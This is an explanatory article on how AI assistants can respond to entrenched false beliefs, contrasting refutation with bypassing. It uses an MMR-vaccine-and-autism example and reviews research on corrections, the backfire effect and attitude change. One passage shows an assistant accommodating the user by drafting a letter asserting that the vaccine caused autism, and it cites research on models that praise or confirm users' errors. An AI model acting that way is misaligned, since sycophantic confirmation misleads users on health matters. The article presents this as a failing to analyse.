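# Redirecting attention or contradicting the claim: how AI assistants can respond to entrenched false beliefs

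## What it means to contradict a claim and to redirect attention

Contradiction and redirection are two ways for an AI assistant to respond to a user who firmly believes something false. An assistant contradicts when it tells the user that the claim is false, with or without reasons. It redirects when it turns the user's attention to something else, such as another fact or a question about what the user wants, without saying that the claim is false. People faced this choice long before chatbots, and psychologists who study misinformation, counsellors, cognitive therapists and philosophers of public debate have proposed answers to it. Their answers differ partly because some want people to hold true beliefs while others want people to act differently, and a conversation can achieve either one without the other.

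### Belief, attitude and behaviour

*Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (Lee and Albarracín, 2025) defines a belief as a judgment of probability that links a thing to some property or outcome, such as "this vaccine causes autism." An attitude is a person's evaluation of how good or bad the thing is. Behaviour is what a person observably does or fails to do in a particular setting, so missing an appointment counts as behaviour. Intention lies between attitude and behaviour, and researchers often record it because asking people about their plans is easier than observing what they do.

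*Toward a cognitive science of beliefs* points out that philosophers have no agreed definition of belief. People hold some beliefs outright and others only to a degree, so a user whose confidence in a claim drops from certainty to 70 percent has changed a belief, even though they would still give the same answer to a yes-or-no question.

Suppose a user is sure that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine caused a nephew's autism. A few weeks after the injection, the boy stopped using words he had known. The user's daughter is now due for the same vaccine, and the user asks an assistant for help with a letter to the clinic refusing it. The belief is that the vaccine caused the autism, the attitude is that the vaccine is a bad thing to give a child, and the behaviour is sending the letter and keeping the daughter unvaccinated.

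The belief that vaccines cause autism is false. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee examined 31 studies from 2010 to 2025 and found no causal link, according to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025) records that the same committee had repeatedly reached this conclusion between 2002 and 2012. The 1998 paper in *The Lancet* that claimed to show a link was fraudulent, as WHO's director-general repeated in the briefing shown in the UN's *WHO / TEDROS PRESSER* (2025).

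However, the user can cite authorities too. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) describes a change to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website suggesting that vaccines may cause autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that the US president had publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism and ordered changes to them, while the health secretary's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link. An assistant that simply appeals to "the health authorities" will therefore have difficulty persuading this user.

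### What makes a belief entrenched

Someone who mistakenly thinks that the MMR vaccine takes three doses will probably accept the correct number, two, on hearing it. The user with the letter has an entrenched belief, which is one that a person holds with high confidence and that has survived earlier counterevidence or is tied to identity, emotion or experience. This user's belief has survived doctors saying that vaccines do not cause autism, and it is tied to the experience of seeing the boy change.

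Entrenchment is partly a matter of what else depends on the belief. Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*, call a theory entrenched when it lies deep in a network of other explanatory beliefs. It may have got there because a lot of evidence supports it, because it embodies basic assumptions about what exists, because it fits the person's other theories, or because it meets a social need such as protecting the ego. They also list seven ways of responding to data that do not fit, and five of them leave the theory exactly as it was. Told about the 31 studies, the user could:

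- ignore them;
- reject them as the work of paid researchers;
- say that studies of whole populations have nothing to do with this boy;
- put them aside until somebody explains them away;
- accept them but read "no link" as "no link in most children".

Another response is to revise part of the theory but keep its core, for example by blaming only the combined injection. People give up the theory only in the last of the seven responses.

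Logicians use entrenchment in a related sense, to rank beliefs by how readily a person should give them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out a formal theory of belief change in which the least entrenched beliefs should go most readily. The theory describes an idealised reasoner, but it shows a risk in contradicting any claim, which is that the user may give up a different belief instead. Once the user knows what the WHO concluded, it is hard to believe both that "the vaccine caused it" and that "the WHO is honest and competent". The user will stop trusting the WHO if that trust is the less entrenched of the two beliefs.

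Confidence in a belief and attachment to it can also differ in strength. Van Leeuwen (2022), in *Two Concepts of Belief Strength*, imagines Johan, a young Afrikaner who tells everyone he meets that his late father opposed apartheid. The story is central to Johan's identity, but he privately suspects it is untrue. He is quite certain that Istanbul used to be Constantinople, yet would lose nothing if it turned out otherwise. Van Leeuwen expects evidence to undo a belief like the one about Constantinople, whereas a belief central to identity is more likely to end because of a conflict of values with the group or its leaders. The user with the letter might be confident in the belief, attached to it, or both, and an assistant can't tell which from "I'm sure."

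### Four kinds of reply

An assistant's possible replies differ in two ways. The assistant may or may not tell the user that the claim is false, and it may or may not offer a reference point other than the claim, meaning a fact, explanation, value, experience or question for the user to attend to.

| | No other reference point | Another reference point |
|---|---|---|
| **Tells the user that the claim is false** | Bare contradiction | Refutation with an alternative |
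| **Does not** | Accommodation or evasion | Redirection |

A bare contradiction of the user with the letter might be: "The MMR vaccine did not cause your nephew's autism. Vaccines don't cause autism, and I'd advise against sending this letter." If the user trusts the assistant, they now believe the vaccine was harmless but have no idea why the boy stopped talking. Otherwise, they keep their original belief and see the assistant as another opponent. Citing the 31 studies would make the reply a refutation, which is contradiction backed by evidence or argument, but it would keep the user's attention on the vaccine and leave the boy's silence unexplained.

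Refutation with an alternative contradicts the claim and offers another explanation for what the user saw. An assistant might say, "The vaccine didn't cause your nephew's autism. A WHO committee reviewed 31 studies and found no causal link. Signs of autism often appear in the second year of life, which is also when many children get their first MMR dose, so it's easy to see why the two looked connected. If you're worried about your daughter, I can help you write to the clinic with questions." If the user accepts this, a different account of the same events replaces the false belief.

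An assistant that redirects could write: "Before you decide, I'd consider the risks to your daughter without the vaccine. Measles spreads very easily and can lead to pneumonia or swelling of the brain, and two doses prevent nearly all cases. Shall we list some questions for her doctor?" The user can agree with all of this and still be certain that the vaccine caused the autism, but may now think the vaccine is worth having despite the danger they see in it. Psychologists have tested this form of redirection, which they call bypassing. Calabrese and Albarracín (2023), in *Bypassing misinformation without confrontation improves policy support as much as correcting it*, describe it as moving attention to other beliefs that support the opposite conclusion. Whether bypassing works is a separate question from whether an honest assistant may leave the user's certainty unchallenged.

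The remaining cell of the table holds two different replies, accommodation and evasion. An assistant accommodates when it answers as if the false assumption were true, here by drafting the letter: "My nephew developed autism as a result of this vaccine, and I will not expose my daughter to the same risk." The user can reasonably infer that the assistant agrees, and now has a polished statement of the belief. An assistant evades when it replies "I can't help with medical letters", and the user learns nothing about vaccines. A one-line letter that declines the vaccine without giving a reason is harder to classify, because the assistant that drafts it has neither endorsed nor questioned the belief but has helped with the refusal.

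### Mixed replies and borderline cases

Real replies are often less clear than these. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models (the systems underlying AI assistants) handle factual errors, labels individual phrases instead of whole replies. Explicit refutation covers wording such as "is false". Indirect pushback covers hedged or softened wording, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". Praise compliments the user's statement, and confirmation treats it as true, even if only in part or in some contexts. One reply can contain all of these. An assistant that calls the user's theory "an insightful observation, though a controversial one" pushes back a little without contradicting the theory, and the user could reasonably think the assistant agrees.

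Correction and accommodation can also occur side by side. Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, score separately whether a reply addresses a patient's false assumption and whether it goes on to answer the question as though the assumption held. In one of their cases a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how best to take out a splinter. A model warns her not to try it herself if the toe is red, then gives her instructions for doing it. The equivalent here would be an assistant that explains that vaccines do not cause autism and then writes the letter saying that one did. (Sambara and colleagues use "redirection" for what clinicians do when they correct a misconception and then turn to the patient's real need. Since the clinician does correct the misconception, that practice belongs under refutation with an alternative.)

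Some responses fall on the border between contradiction and redirection. In *Can “More Speech” Counter Ignorant Speech?* (2019), the philosopher Maxime Lepoutre distinguishes "negative" counterspeech, which denies a falsehood, from "positive" counterspeech, which affirms a truth that entails or implies that the falsehood is false, without stating the denial. Against the claim that Britain paid the European Union £350 million a week, a positive campaign would publicise what Britain really paid and what it got back, without mentioning the false figure. For the user with the letter, the positive version might be: "Autism is largely genetic, and the differences in brain development behind it begin before birth." This counts as redirection because the assistant does not say that the claim is false. But unlike information about measles, it bears on what caused the boy's autism, so a user who thinks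 it through will find the vaccine explanation hard to keep.

Lepoutre prefers the positive form because he thinks a denial keeps the falsehood salient by repeating it. In reply, the philosopher Rachel Fraser argues that salience is the wrong explanation for why counterspeech fails. Lepoutre concedes that a suitable truth is not always available. Insisting that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii brings up the rumour about Kenya, since hardly anyone would otherwise mention his birthplace. The sentence about genes has a similar problem, because someone who blamed a vaccine a moment earlier will probably hear it as a denial.

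### What redirection is not

Redirection stays on the subject, so an assistant that responds to the letter by admiring its layout or asking about the user's weekend isn't redirecting. The danger of measles bears directly on whether to vaccinate the daughter, even though it has no bearing on the nephew. Lepoutre defends positive counterspeech on similar grounds, but positive counterspeech requires a closer connection, because the truth it affirms has to bear on the disputed claim itself.

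An assistant can express empathy with either approach. "It must have been frightening to watch him lose his words" can come before "but the vaccine didn't cause it" or before the facts about measles. The empathy needs careful wording, because sympathy for what the user went through is compatible with the truth, but "you're right to be worried about this vaccine" confirms the claim.

Questions can likewise serve either approach. "What would you make of 31 studies that found no link?" presents counterevidence and is close to a refutation. "What matters most to you in protecting your daughter?" redirects attention. Questions can also come before and after a plain correction. Lee and Albarracín describe a technique from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. The practitioner asks what the person already understands, respectfully offers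 new information, and then asks what the person makes of it. A gentle tone or the use of questions therefore doesn't reliably show which approach an assistant has taken.

### Three measures of success

A researcher could test whether one of these replies worked by asking the user how likely it is that the vaccine caused the autism (belief), asking how good or bad it would be to vaccinate the daughter (attitude), or checking some months later whether she had the injection (behaviour). A reply may change one of these without changing the others.

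A little arithmetic shows how belief and attitude can separate. On one traditional account, an attitude is the sum of a person's beliefs about a thing, each weighted by how good or bad the outcome would be:

attitude = (probability₁ × value₁) + (probability₂ × value₂) + …

Suppose the user sees a 0.9 chance that the vaccine would make the daughter autistic, an outcome the user values at −10, and a 0.3 chance that it would spare her a serious illness, valued at +10. The user's attitude is then −9 + 3 = −6. A refutation that lowers the first probability to 0.4 changes the attitude to −4 + 3 = −1. A redirecting reply that raises the second probability to 0.8 and leaves the first at 0.9 also produces −9 + 8 = −1. Both replies lead to the same attitude toward the vaccine, but after the redirecting reply the user is still 90 percent sure that it causes autism and may well tell the nephew's parents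 so.

The figures are invented, and people don't weigh their beliefs this precisely. Calabrese and Albarracín point out that people rarely have all their relevant beliefs in mind at once. Reminding the user of something they already knew about measles could therefore shift their attitude without changing any of the probabilities. The effect could also wear off the next time they think of the nephew.

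Correcting a belief does not always change behaviour. Lee and Albarracín argue that a belief is likely to guide action when three conditions hold: the person considers it with a decision in view, the chain of reasoning from belief to action is short, and the link between them survives in memory. "The vaccine causes severe side effects" leads to refusal in two steps, by way of "it is harmful", while "Drug companies fabricated the pandemic" needs several more. The user with the letter has a decision to make and a short chain, so a successful refutation has a fair chance of changing what happens to the daughter. The memory condition may not hold, though. After years of refusing vaccines, a person may go on refusing from settled dislike with the original reason long forgotten, and correcting that reason would then change nothing. Behaviour can also change while the belief stays the same, as when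 a parent who still blames the vaccine gives in because a school requires it.

Whether a response should be judged by its effect on beliefs or on behaviour depends on the job. Lee and Albarracín hold that teachers and journalists must make sure people's beliefs are accurate even when no action follows, while public health officials should aim to curb a misconception only if it drives behaviour. An assistant asked for the letter has part of each job, because the user relies on it for the truth about the nephew and the daughter's protection depends on what the user does next.

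## How direct refutation works and how often it backfires

People can accept that a claim is false and still reason as if it were true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert demonstrated it in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), where they had participants read a story about a warehouse fire, told in a series of short reports. An early report mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one told some participants that the closet had been empty. Everyone then answered questions such as why there had been so much smoke. Many who had read the correction still blamed the paint and gas, even though they could recall it.

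### The gap that a correction leaves

The usual explanation is that readers build a connected account of the fire as they read the reports. In that account, the paint and gas explain the smoke and explosions, and suggest that somebody was careless. The correction that the closet was empty removes the cause but leaves the fire and thick smoke unexplained. When readers are then asked about the smoke, they still cite the paint because it is the only explanation they have.

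In a further experiment, some participants also learned of evidence pointing to arson. They mentioned the paint and gas less often than participants who had learned only that the closet was empty. Arson gave them another explanation for the fire, so they had less need of the paint and gas. A denial alone, however firm, doesn't provide another explanation.

A bare contradiction leaves the same kind of gap for the user who wants a letter refusing the MMR vaccine. An alternative has to explain both the boy's autism and its timing. Telling the user that autism is largely genetic doesn't explain the timing, which is what convinced them. The assistant also needs to explain that signs of autism often appear around the age when children get the vaccine.

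A good refutation therefore supplies a reference point, as redirection does. Researchers in this field use "retraction" for a correction that only labels a claim as false and "refutation" for one that also explains why. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) cites five studies, including Johnson and Seifert's, in which refutation worked better than retraction.

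A second explanation of continued influence, besides the gap, is how memory works. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) describes an account in which a question automatically brings the false claim to mind because the claim is familiar, while remembering the correction takes a separate effort that may fail. Familiarity outlasts memory for the correction's details, which fades over days and weeks. On this account, the user could sincerely agree with the assistant today and still think of the nephew first when the clinic's reminder arrives next month. The two explanations are compatible, and both favour detailed corrections, because an alternative cause fills the gap and a correction with reasons is easier to remember than the word "false".

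Continued influence also affects how researchers should measure success, because a person may rate a claim as false and still rely on it in an inference. The user might answer "no, I suppose not" when asked whether vaccines cause autism, then tell a friend that the nephew was fine until his injection. Ecker and his co-authors asked participants to draw inferences before asking whether they believed the claim, partly because the direct question makes the claim more familiar.

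### Whether to repeat the false claim

Denying that vaccines cause autism usually means mentioning the two together. People tend to find repeated statements more believable (the illusory truth effect), so for years many researchers advised communicators not to repeat a myth while correcting it. Lepoutre argues for affirming truths instead of denying falsehoods because of a similar worry that denial makes the falsehood more salient.

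There is little evidence that repeating a myth makes a correction backfire. According to Ecker and colleagues, the only clear demonstration was in an unpublished manuscript by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz. Half an hour after reading a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine, participants misremembered many of the myths as facts and had a lower opinion of the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer. Cameron and colleagues later compared ways of correcting flu-vaccine myths and found that all of them reduced misconceptions a week later. Listing myths beside facts worked best, and giving only facts worked least well.

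Ecker and colleagues then looked for the effect where it seemed most likely, in people who first hear of a false claim from its correction. They chose obscure claims and gave some participants only a fact-check, which repeated the claim under a "TRUE" or "FALSE" tag with no explanation. In the first experiment they waited a week before testing so that memory of the tag could fade. Results varied across the three experiments, which had 1,718 participants in total, but overall, people who had seen only the corrections believed the false claims no more than people who had never encountered the claims.

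However, earlier work that Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues describe found that, over a week, affirming a fact changed beliefs more lastingly than retracting a myth. "People use all of their brain" may therefore have a more lasting effect on a reader's beliefs than "it is false that people use only 10 percent of their brain", even if the second sentence does no harm.

The same researchers tested whether a correction should begin with the myth, begin with the fact, or leave the myth out. In their first experiment, 588 Americans read an article in which contrarian scientists disputed the human causes of climate change, then a correction in one of the three formats. On a five-point scale of accurate beliefs, the groups averaged 3.54 with the myth first, 3.64 with the fact first and 3.50 with facts alone, which is no meaningful difference. The groups did differ when they estimated what share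 of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, which the correction gave as 97 percent. Those who read the myth first answered 77 percent on average, against 89 and 88 percent in the other groups. However, this was a single question, and the researchers caution that it may be unreliable. In the last of their four experiments, the myth-first order did better after a delay. They concluded that the order matters little if the correction contains the key ingredients.

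An assistant has even less reason than a journalist to avoid naming the claim. A newspaper may introduce a rumour to readers who have never heard it, but the user with the letter has just typed the claim into the chat.

### The search for the backfire effect

A more serious worry is that people who care about a false belief will respond to a correction by defending the belief and end up holding it more strongly. The best-known demonstration of this backfire effect is in Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes the experiment. Participants read a mock news article with a real quotation from President George W. Bush implying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction at the time of the 2003 US invasion. Some versions added the official Duelfer Report's conclusion that Iraq had neither stockpiles nor an active weapons programme.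 Conservatives who read this correction agreed more strongly that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who did not.

If backfiring were typical, correcting people could be "worse than useless", as Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) put it. An assistant would do better to say nothing about the vaccine, and redirection would look like the only safe choice.

To learn when backfire occurs, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter showed more than 10,000 participants misleading statements by American politicians on 52 issues, with or without a correction based on data from a neutral government source, and asked how far they agreed. The Institute for Public Relations' *The Elusive Backfire Effect* reports that people generally moved towards the facts and that none of the experiments produced backfire, even when the speaker and the claim suited the participant's own politics.

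In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) trace much of the backfire that some careful researchers had seen to noise in people's answers. Suppose somebody has never thought about whether Marmite, a British yeast spread, contains meat. On a scale from 0 to 10, they might rate their belief that it does as 4 today and 6 in three weeks, for no particular reason. If they happened to see a correction in between, the change would look like backfire.

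To measure this noise, the researchers ran two experiments with 388 and 532 participants, who rated 21 false claims and rated them again three weeks later. After first rating each claim, one group read a correction that called it false, explained why in two or three sentences and referred to a reputable source. The control group read no corrections, so corrections could not have caused any change in its ratings. The researchers counted a rise of two or more points as backfire in the corrected group and compared it with equally large rises in the control group. In the first experiment, ratings rose by that much for an average of 12.65 percent of corrected participants per claim, compared with 24.03 percent of controls. Without the control group, a researcher would have reported that corrections backfired for about one person in eight.

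The researchers also calculated each claim's reliability, meaning how closely the control group's second ratings matched its first. The less reliable the claim, the more often correcting it seemed to backfire, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 in the two experiments. An earlier review by some of the same researchers found a similar pattern. Single questions, which are usually less reliable than several questions combined, made up half of the measures in that review but accounted for 81 percent of the reported backfire effects.

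Correcting claims that participants thought important or believed strongly was no more likely to backfire than correcting other claims. This is encouraging for anyone correcting an entrenched belief, but the finding compares claims, not people. A claim that most participants believed fairly strongly is different from one that a particular participant connects with their family history. Swire-Thompson and colleagues did not recruit committed conspiracy theorists, and they name strength of identity and a sense of acute threat as possible causes of backfire that still need testing.

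In a 2017 experiment, Pluviano and colleagues reported that a list of vaccine myths and facts strengthened belief in the myths. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a repeat of that experiment that used several questions instead of one, took measurements before the correction and a week after it, and found no such backfire.

A correction may still backfire when people distrust whoever makes it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports an experiment in which some participants had reason to be sceptical of the source of a correction. In their written answers, these participants relied on the false claim more than people who had seen no correction. One reasoned that since "they" denied that a sports arena had caused a government deficit, it probably had. The same participants showed no backfire on rating scales, so even this result depends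 on the measure. A user who thinks AI companies protect drug companies might reason in the same way about an assistant's correction.

Nyhan later argued in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021) that research and media coverage after the 2010 experiment had exaggerated the backfire effect, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. Fear of backfire is therefore a poor reason for an assistant to avoid telling a user that a claim is false. There may be other reasons. The experiments measured belief, but a correction can also go badly if the user closes the chat in annoyance or stops asking the assistant about vaccines.

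### Averaging what corrections do with what they leave undone

Researchers usually express how much a correction helps as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, a *d* of 0.4 is a difference of 10 points.

In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis, a statistical synthesis of earlier experiments, on correcting false claims about science. It covered 74 experiments and about 60,000 participants, according to the press release *Research identifies factors that make correcting misinformation about science more successful* (2023). They reported a debunking effect of *d* = 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and wrote in the abstract that attempts to debunk such misinformation were "on average, not successful".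 After finding some coding errors, they revised the effect to 0.11, which was still indistinguishable from zero.

The dispute is about what this number measures. The meta-analysis included two kinds of comparison. The correction effect is how far belief falls after the correction. The persistence effect is how much higher belief remains than it was before people encountered the false claim, or than it is among people who never encountered it. Chan and Albarracín gave the persistence effects a minus sign and averaged the two kinds together. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) argues that this is much like evaluating a diet by averaging success and shortfall. Someone who hoped to lose ten pounds and lost five has succeeded by five and fallen short by five, but averaging +5 and −5 would wrongly suggest that the diet did nothing.

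Suppose people rate the claim that a vaccine causes some illness at 20 out of 100, raise their rating to 60 after reading a false report, and then read a correction. The table shows the averaging method's result for four possible outcomes.

| Belief after the correction | Correction effect | Persistence effect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (all the damage undone) | +40 | 0 | +20 |
| 40 (half undone) | +20 | −20 | 0 |
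| 50 (a quarter undone) | +10 | −30 | −10 |
| 60 (none undone) | 0 | −40 | −20 |

On Chan and Albarracín's measure, a correction scores zero if it removes half of a false report's influence on belief. If the report raised belief by 40 points, a correction that lowered it by only 10 would get a negative score. They call a negative score a backfiring effect, so by their definition a correction could backfire without raising anyone's belief. This is very different from the effect that Nyhan and Reifler reported.

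The data look more ordinary when the two kinds of effect are separated. Simmons calculated a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of −0.39, both clearly different from zero. People lowered their belief but did not give it up entirely, as one would expect from Johnson and Seifert's work. Simmons adds that nobody should quote even these figures as the effect of correction, because the experiments differ too much for any average to mean much.

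Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) raised the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in the same journal as the meta-analysis. They attributed the null result to the pooling and estimated that 35 percent of the papers they examined cited that result as evidence that corrections have little or no effect.

Chan and Albarracín defend the pooling in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). They argue that debunking a belief means overturning it, not merely weakening it, so any belief that remains afterwards should count against the correction. Only 28 percent of the experiments reported both effects, and 45 percent reported only the correction effect, so they had to combine the two to use every available result. They add that combining different measures is routine in meta-analysis, and that they were mainly interested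 in what makes corrections more or less effective, not in the overall average.

Their other argument concerns publication bias. Among the correction effects, weak results seemed to be missing, as though researchers had left failed corrections unpublished. Among the persistence effects, the missing results seemed to be those where little false belief persisted. Pooling the two produced a more balanced set of results. This is a good reason to suspect that the correction effect on its own is too high, but a weaker reason to trust the pooled average. Two opposite biases can cancel out on a graph even if the average doesn't measure what most readers want to know, which is whether people believe a false claim less after a correction.

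The two sides nearly agree on that question. Chan and Albarracín report a correction effect of 0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50, and say they never suggested that corrections had no effect. Simmons's 0.48 comes from the same data under a different statistical model. An independent re-analysis, *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results but found that the size and significance of the debunking effect varied with the method of analysis. Later in the same month as the exchange, Albarracín and one of the critics, Briony Swire-Thompson, co-wrote a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues' *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025).

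The 0.39 is much smaller than the 1.14 to 1.33 that Chan, Albarracín and others found in a 2017 meta-analysis of corrections. Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy's review of 65 studies with 23,604 participants, which PsyPost covered, found a moderate effect across science, health, politics, marketing and crime. The most likely reason for the difference is that people already have opinions about science topics such as vaccines and the climate, but not about an imaginary warehouse in a laboratory study. The lower figure is probably the better guide for an assistant dealing with entrenched beliefs, though it may still overstate how well corrections work.

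These figures also measure only belief. Coppock and colleagues (2023), reviewing earlier work on fact-checks of politicians, note that fact-checks make both Democrats and Republicans more accurate but hardly change their attitudes to the politician or group in question. We therefore can't tell from the size of the correction effect whether refutation or bypassing is better at changing what people favour.

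### Conspiracy theories and election fraud

Conspiracy theories are a harder test for refutation because believers can treat a denial as part of the cover-up. Lukasz Stasielowicz's *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, published in the *European Journal of Social Psychology*, combined 273 effects from 56 samples totalling 27,996 participants. On average, the interventions reduced belief by *g* = 0.16 (*g* is nearly the same measure as *d*), or about 4 points on the 100-point scale above. This average includes both general lessons in scepticism and refutations of particular theories. Stasielowicz estimates that the effect could exceed 0.3 for interventions that follow several evidence-based recommendations, such as checking the theory's specific claims and matching the content to the belief.

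Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports that offering another explanation for the events also seemed to help, which fits the idea of a gap that needs filling. Checking dates, numbers and internal contradictions worked better than ridicule or general rules for sceptical thinking. Interventions worked slightly better where initial belief was moderate or high, possibly because there was more belief to reduce. Stasielowicz told Dolan that some interventions barely changed beliefs and others seemed to strengthen them, but some apparent increases will occur by chance, as the Marmite example shows. The evidence is also poor. Stasielowicz judged 82 percent of the studies to be at high risk of bias, many had too few participants, and few followed participants for long. People who read arguments against a conspiracy theory in a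 study can also usually guess what the researcher hopes to find.

Beliefs about election fraud show how much the amount of evidence can matter. Many Republicans in the United States believe that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election, and short corrections have done little to change this. Carey and colleagues (2024) distinguish accepting a correction of one claim from extrapolating it to wider beliefs. In work on Arizona's 2022 election for governor, they found that people could accept corrections of specific fraud claims without changing their view of how common fraud was. The user with the letter might similarly concede the point about autism but still distrust vaccines in general.

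Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, tested far more extensive refutation. In the four days before the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 871 conservative Republicans to one of two online courses. The treatment course had about 24 modules on subjects such as the chain of custody for ballots and voting by non-citizens. It refuted well-known false claims from both parties, including a claim by Democrats that the Trump campaign had worked with Russia to alter vote tallies in 2016. The control course covered the three branches of government. Both courses included quizzes and an AI tutor, and the researchers paid participants in both for learning the facts but not for changing their minds.

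On a 100-point scale, the treatment raised confidence in American elections by 9.6 points more than the control course (*d* = 0.64), and confidence in the 2020 election by 10.9 points more (*d* = 0.71). Among participants who started below the middle of the scale, the gains were about 15 points on both measures. In this case participants did extrapolate, as they also became more confident about the coming election, which the course had not discussed.

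Two weeks later the gains had shrunk to 3.6 and 3.4 points. These estimates are conservative because the researchers assumed that anyone who did not return had gone back to their original view. In the meantime Donald Trump had won the election, and confidence had risen slightly in the control group as well. About a third of the immediate effect remained. That is less than "durably" in the title might suggest, but it still shows that evidence can shift a belief tied to political identity.

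The participants were unusually willing, however. Before assigning anyone to a course, the researchers excluded people who did not want to join a long study, and those who finished earned $8.85 on average. The researchers acknowledge that they may have attracted Republicans more open to new information than most. The course also combined refutation with extensive information about how elections work, so we can't attribute its effect to the refutations alone. An AI assistant can't pay its users to study 24 modules, but it can supply a lot of evidence in response to a person's own reasons.

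### Doubt about true claims

Corrections might also make people doubt true claims. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested this in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page that contained fact-checks, tips for spotting unreliable news, or news coverage of misinformation. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and several false political claims.

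In the United States, fact-checks that named the politician behind a false claim lowered the rated accuracy of false claims by 0.35 points and of true claims by 0.11 points. Fact-checks that focused on the claim itself lowered ratings of false claims by a similar amount (0.37 points) and had no statistically significant effect on ratings of true claims. In Poland the pattern reversed, and only the fact-checks focused on the claim made people more sceptical of true statements. The American results therefore don't support a general rule of leaving out the politician. In Hong Kong none of the effects was significant. When the researchers contacted the American participants again a week later, the effects on ratings of both true and false claims had disappeared.

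Hoes and colleagues point out that most people see far more true claims than false ones. If someone reads ten true claims for every false one, a loss of 0.11 on each true claim outweighs a gain of 0.35 on the false one. But the two kinds of fact-check were the only interventions that made Americans better at telling true claims from false ones. General warnings about misinformation did not, so an assistant has reason to refute the particular claim instead of telling the user to be careful about what they read online.

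Correcting a user many times over several months differs from showing someone two posts, and the doubt might build up or never appear. In the case of the letter, the assistant can at least make clear which parts of the user's account it accepts. The boy did lose words soon after the injection. If the assistant rejects only the claim about the cause, the user has less reason to conclude that their own memory, or everything they have read about vaccines, is unreliable.

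## How bypassing a false claim works and what it leaves in place

Bypassing aims to change a person's attitude without addressing the false belief behind it. The user with the letter objects to the MMR vaccine mainly because of the nephew, but also has beliefs about measles, the daughter's doctor and what other parents do, and any of these could affect the decision. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Instead of Refuting Misinformation Head On, Try Bypassing It*, Dolores Albarracín similarly says that a fear that vaccines cause autism might be one influence on a person's attitude to them, but people "hold many beliefs at once", and drawing attention to positive ones can change their minds.

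### Outweighing a belief instead of changing it

Psychologists' name for the account of attitudes as weighted sums of beliefs is the expectancy-value model:

attitude = sum of (belief strength × evaluation)

Belief strength is the probability in the earlier vaccine example, and evaluation is the value. Calabrese and Albarracín point out that the sum covers only the beliefs a person has in mind at the time.

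Suppose someone thinks genetically modified (GM) corn has a 0.6 chance of causing allergic reactions, and values that outcome at −3. A correction might lower the 0.6 to 0.2. A bypassing reply might instead persuade them that GM crops have a 0.6 chance of reducing hunger, an outcome they value at +2.

| Beliefs in mind | Calculation | Attitude | Strength of the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 0.6 × −3 | −1.8 | 0.6 |
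| Harm, after correction | 0.2 × −3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Harm and benefit, after bypassing | (0.6 × −3) + (0.6 × 2) | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Harm and benefit, after both | (0.2 × −3) + (0.6 × 2) | +0.6 | 0.2 |
| Benefit only | 0.6 × 2 | +1.2 | 0.6 |

As in the vaccine example, correction and bypassing improve the attitude by the same amount, but only correction weakens the false belief. The last row shows the best case for bypassing, in which the person thinks about hunger and not about allergies at all. This effect may not last. If the person sees the corn in a shop next week and thinks only of allergies, the attitude returns to −1.8, while someone who still accepts the correction will be at −0.6.

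How much bypassing can achieve depends on how the person's beliefs are organised. Calabrese and Albarracín say that if an attitude depends on a single belief, correcting that belief should be essential. If it depends on several, it may be enough to remind the person of another belief they already hold or to introduce a new one. They also warn that bypassing may fail to redirect attention when the false claim comes to mind very easily.

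### Three experiments on genetically modified food

Calabrese and Albarracín tested the idea in Experiment 1 by having 360 people recruited online read a false news article of about 210 words, which claimed that a new GM corn product had caused severe allergic reactions. They then assigned the participants at random to groups. One group read the bypassing article, which described how GM crops could relieve world hunger. Another read a correction that refuted the claim with facts and gave an alternative explanation. The control group read nothing more.

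Experiment 2 had 303 participants and used a bypassing article about how GM crops could help bees. The control group read about airport travel, so that everyone read a similar amount. Experiment 3 had 772 participants who roughly matched the US population, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. The false article this time described a well-known study that linked GM corn to tumours in rodents and that its journal later retracted. A fourth group read only about parks and airports.

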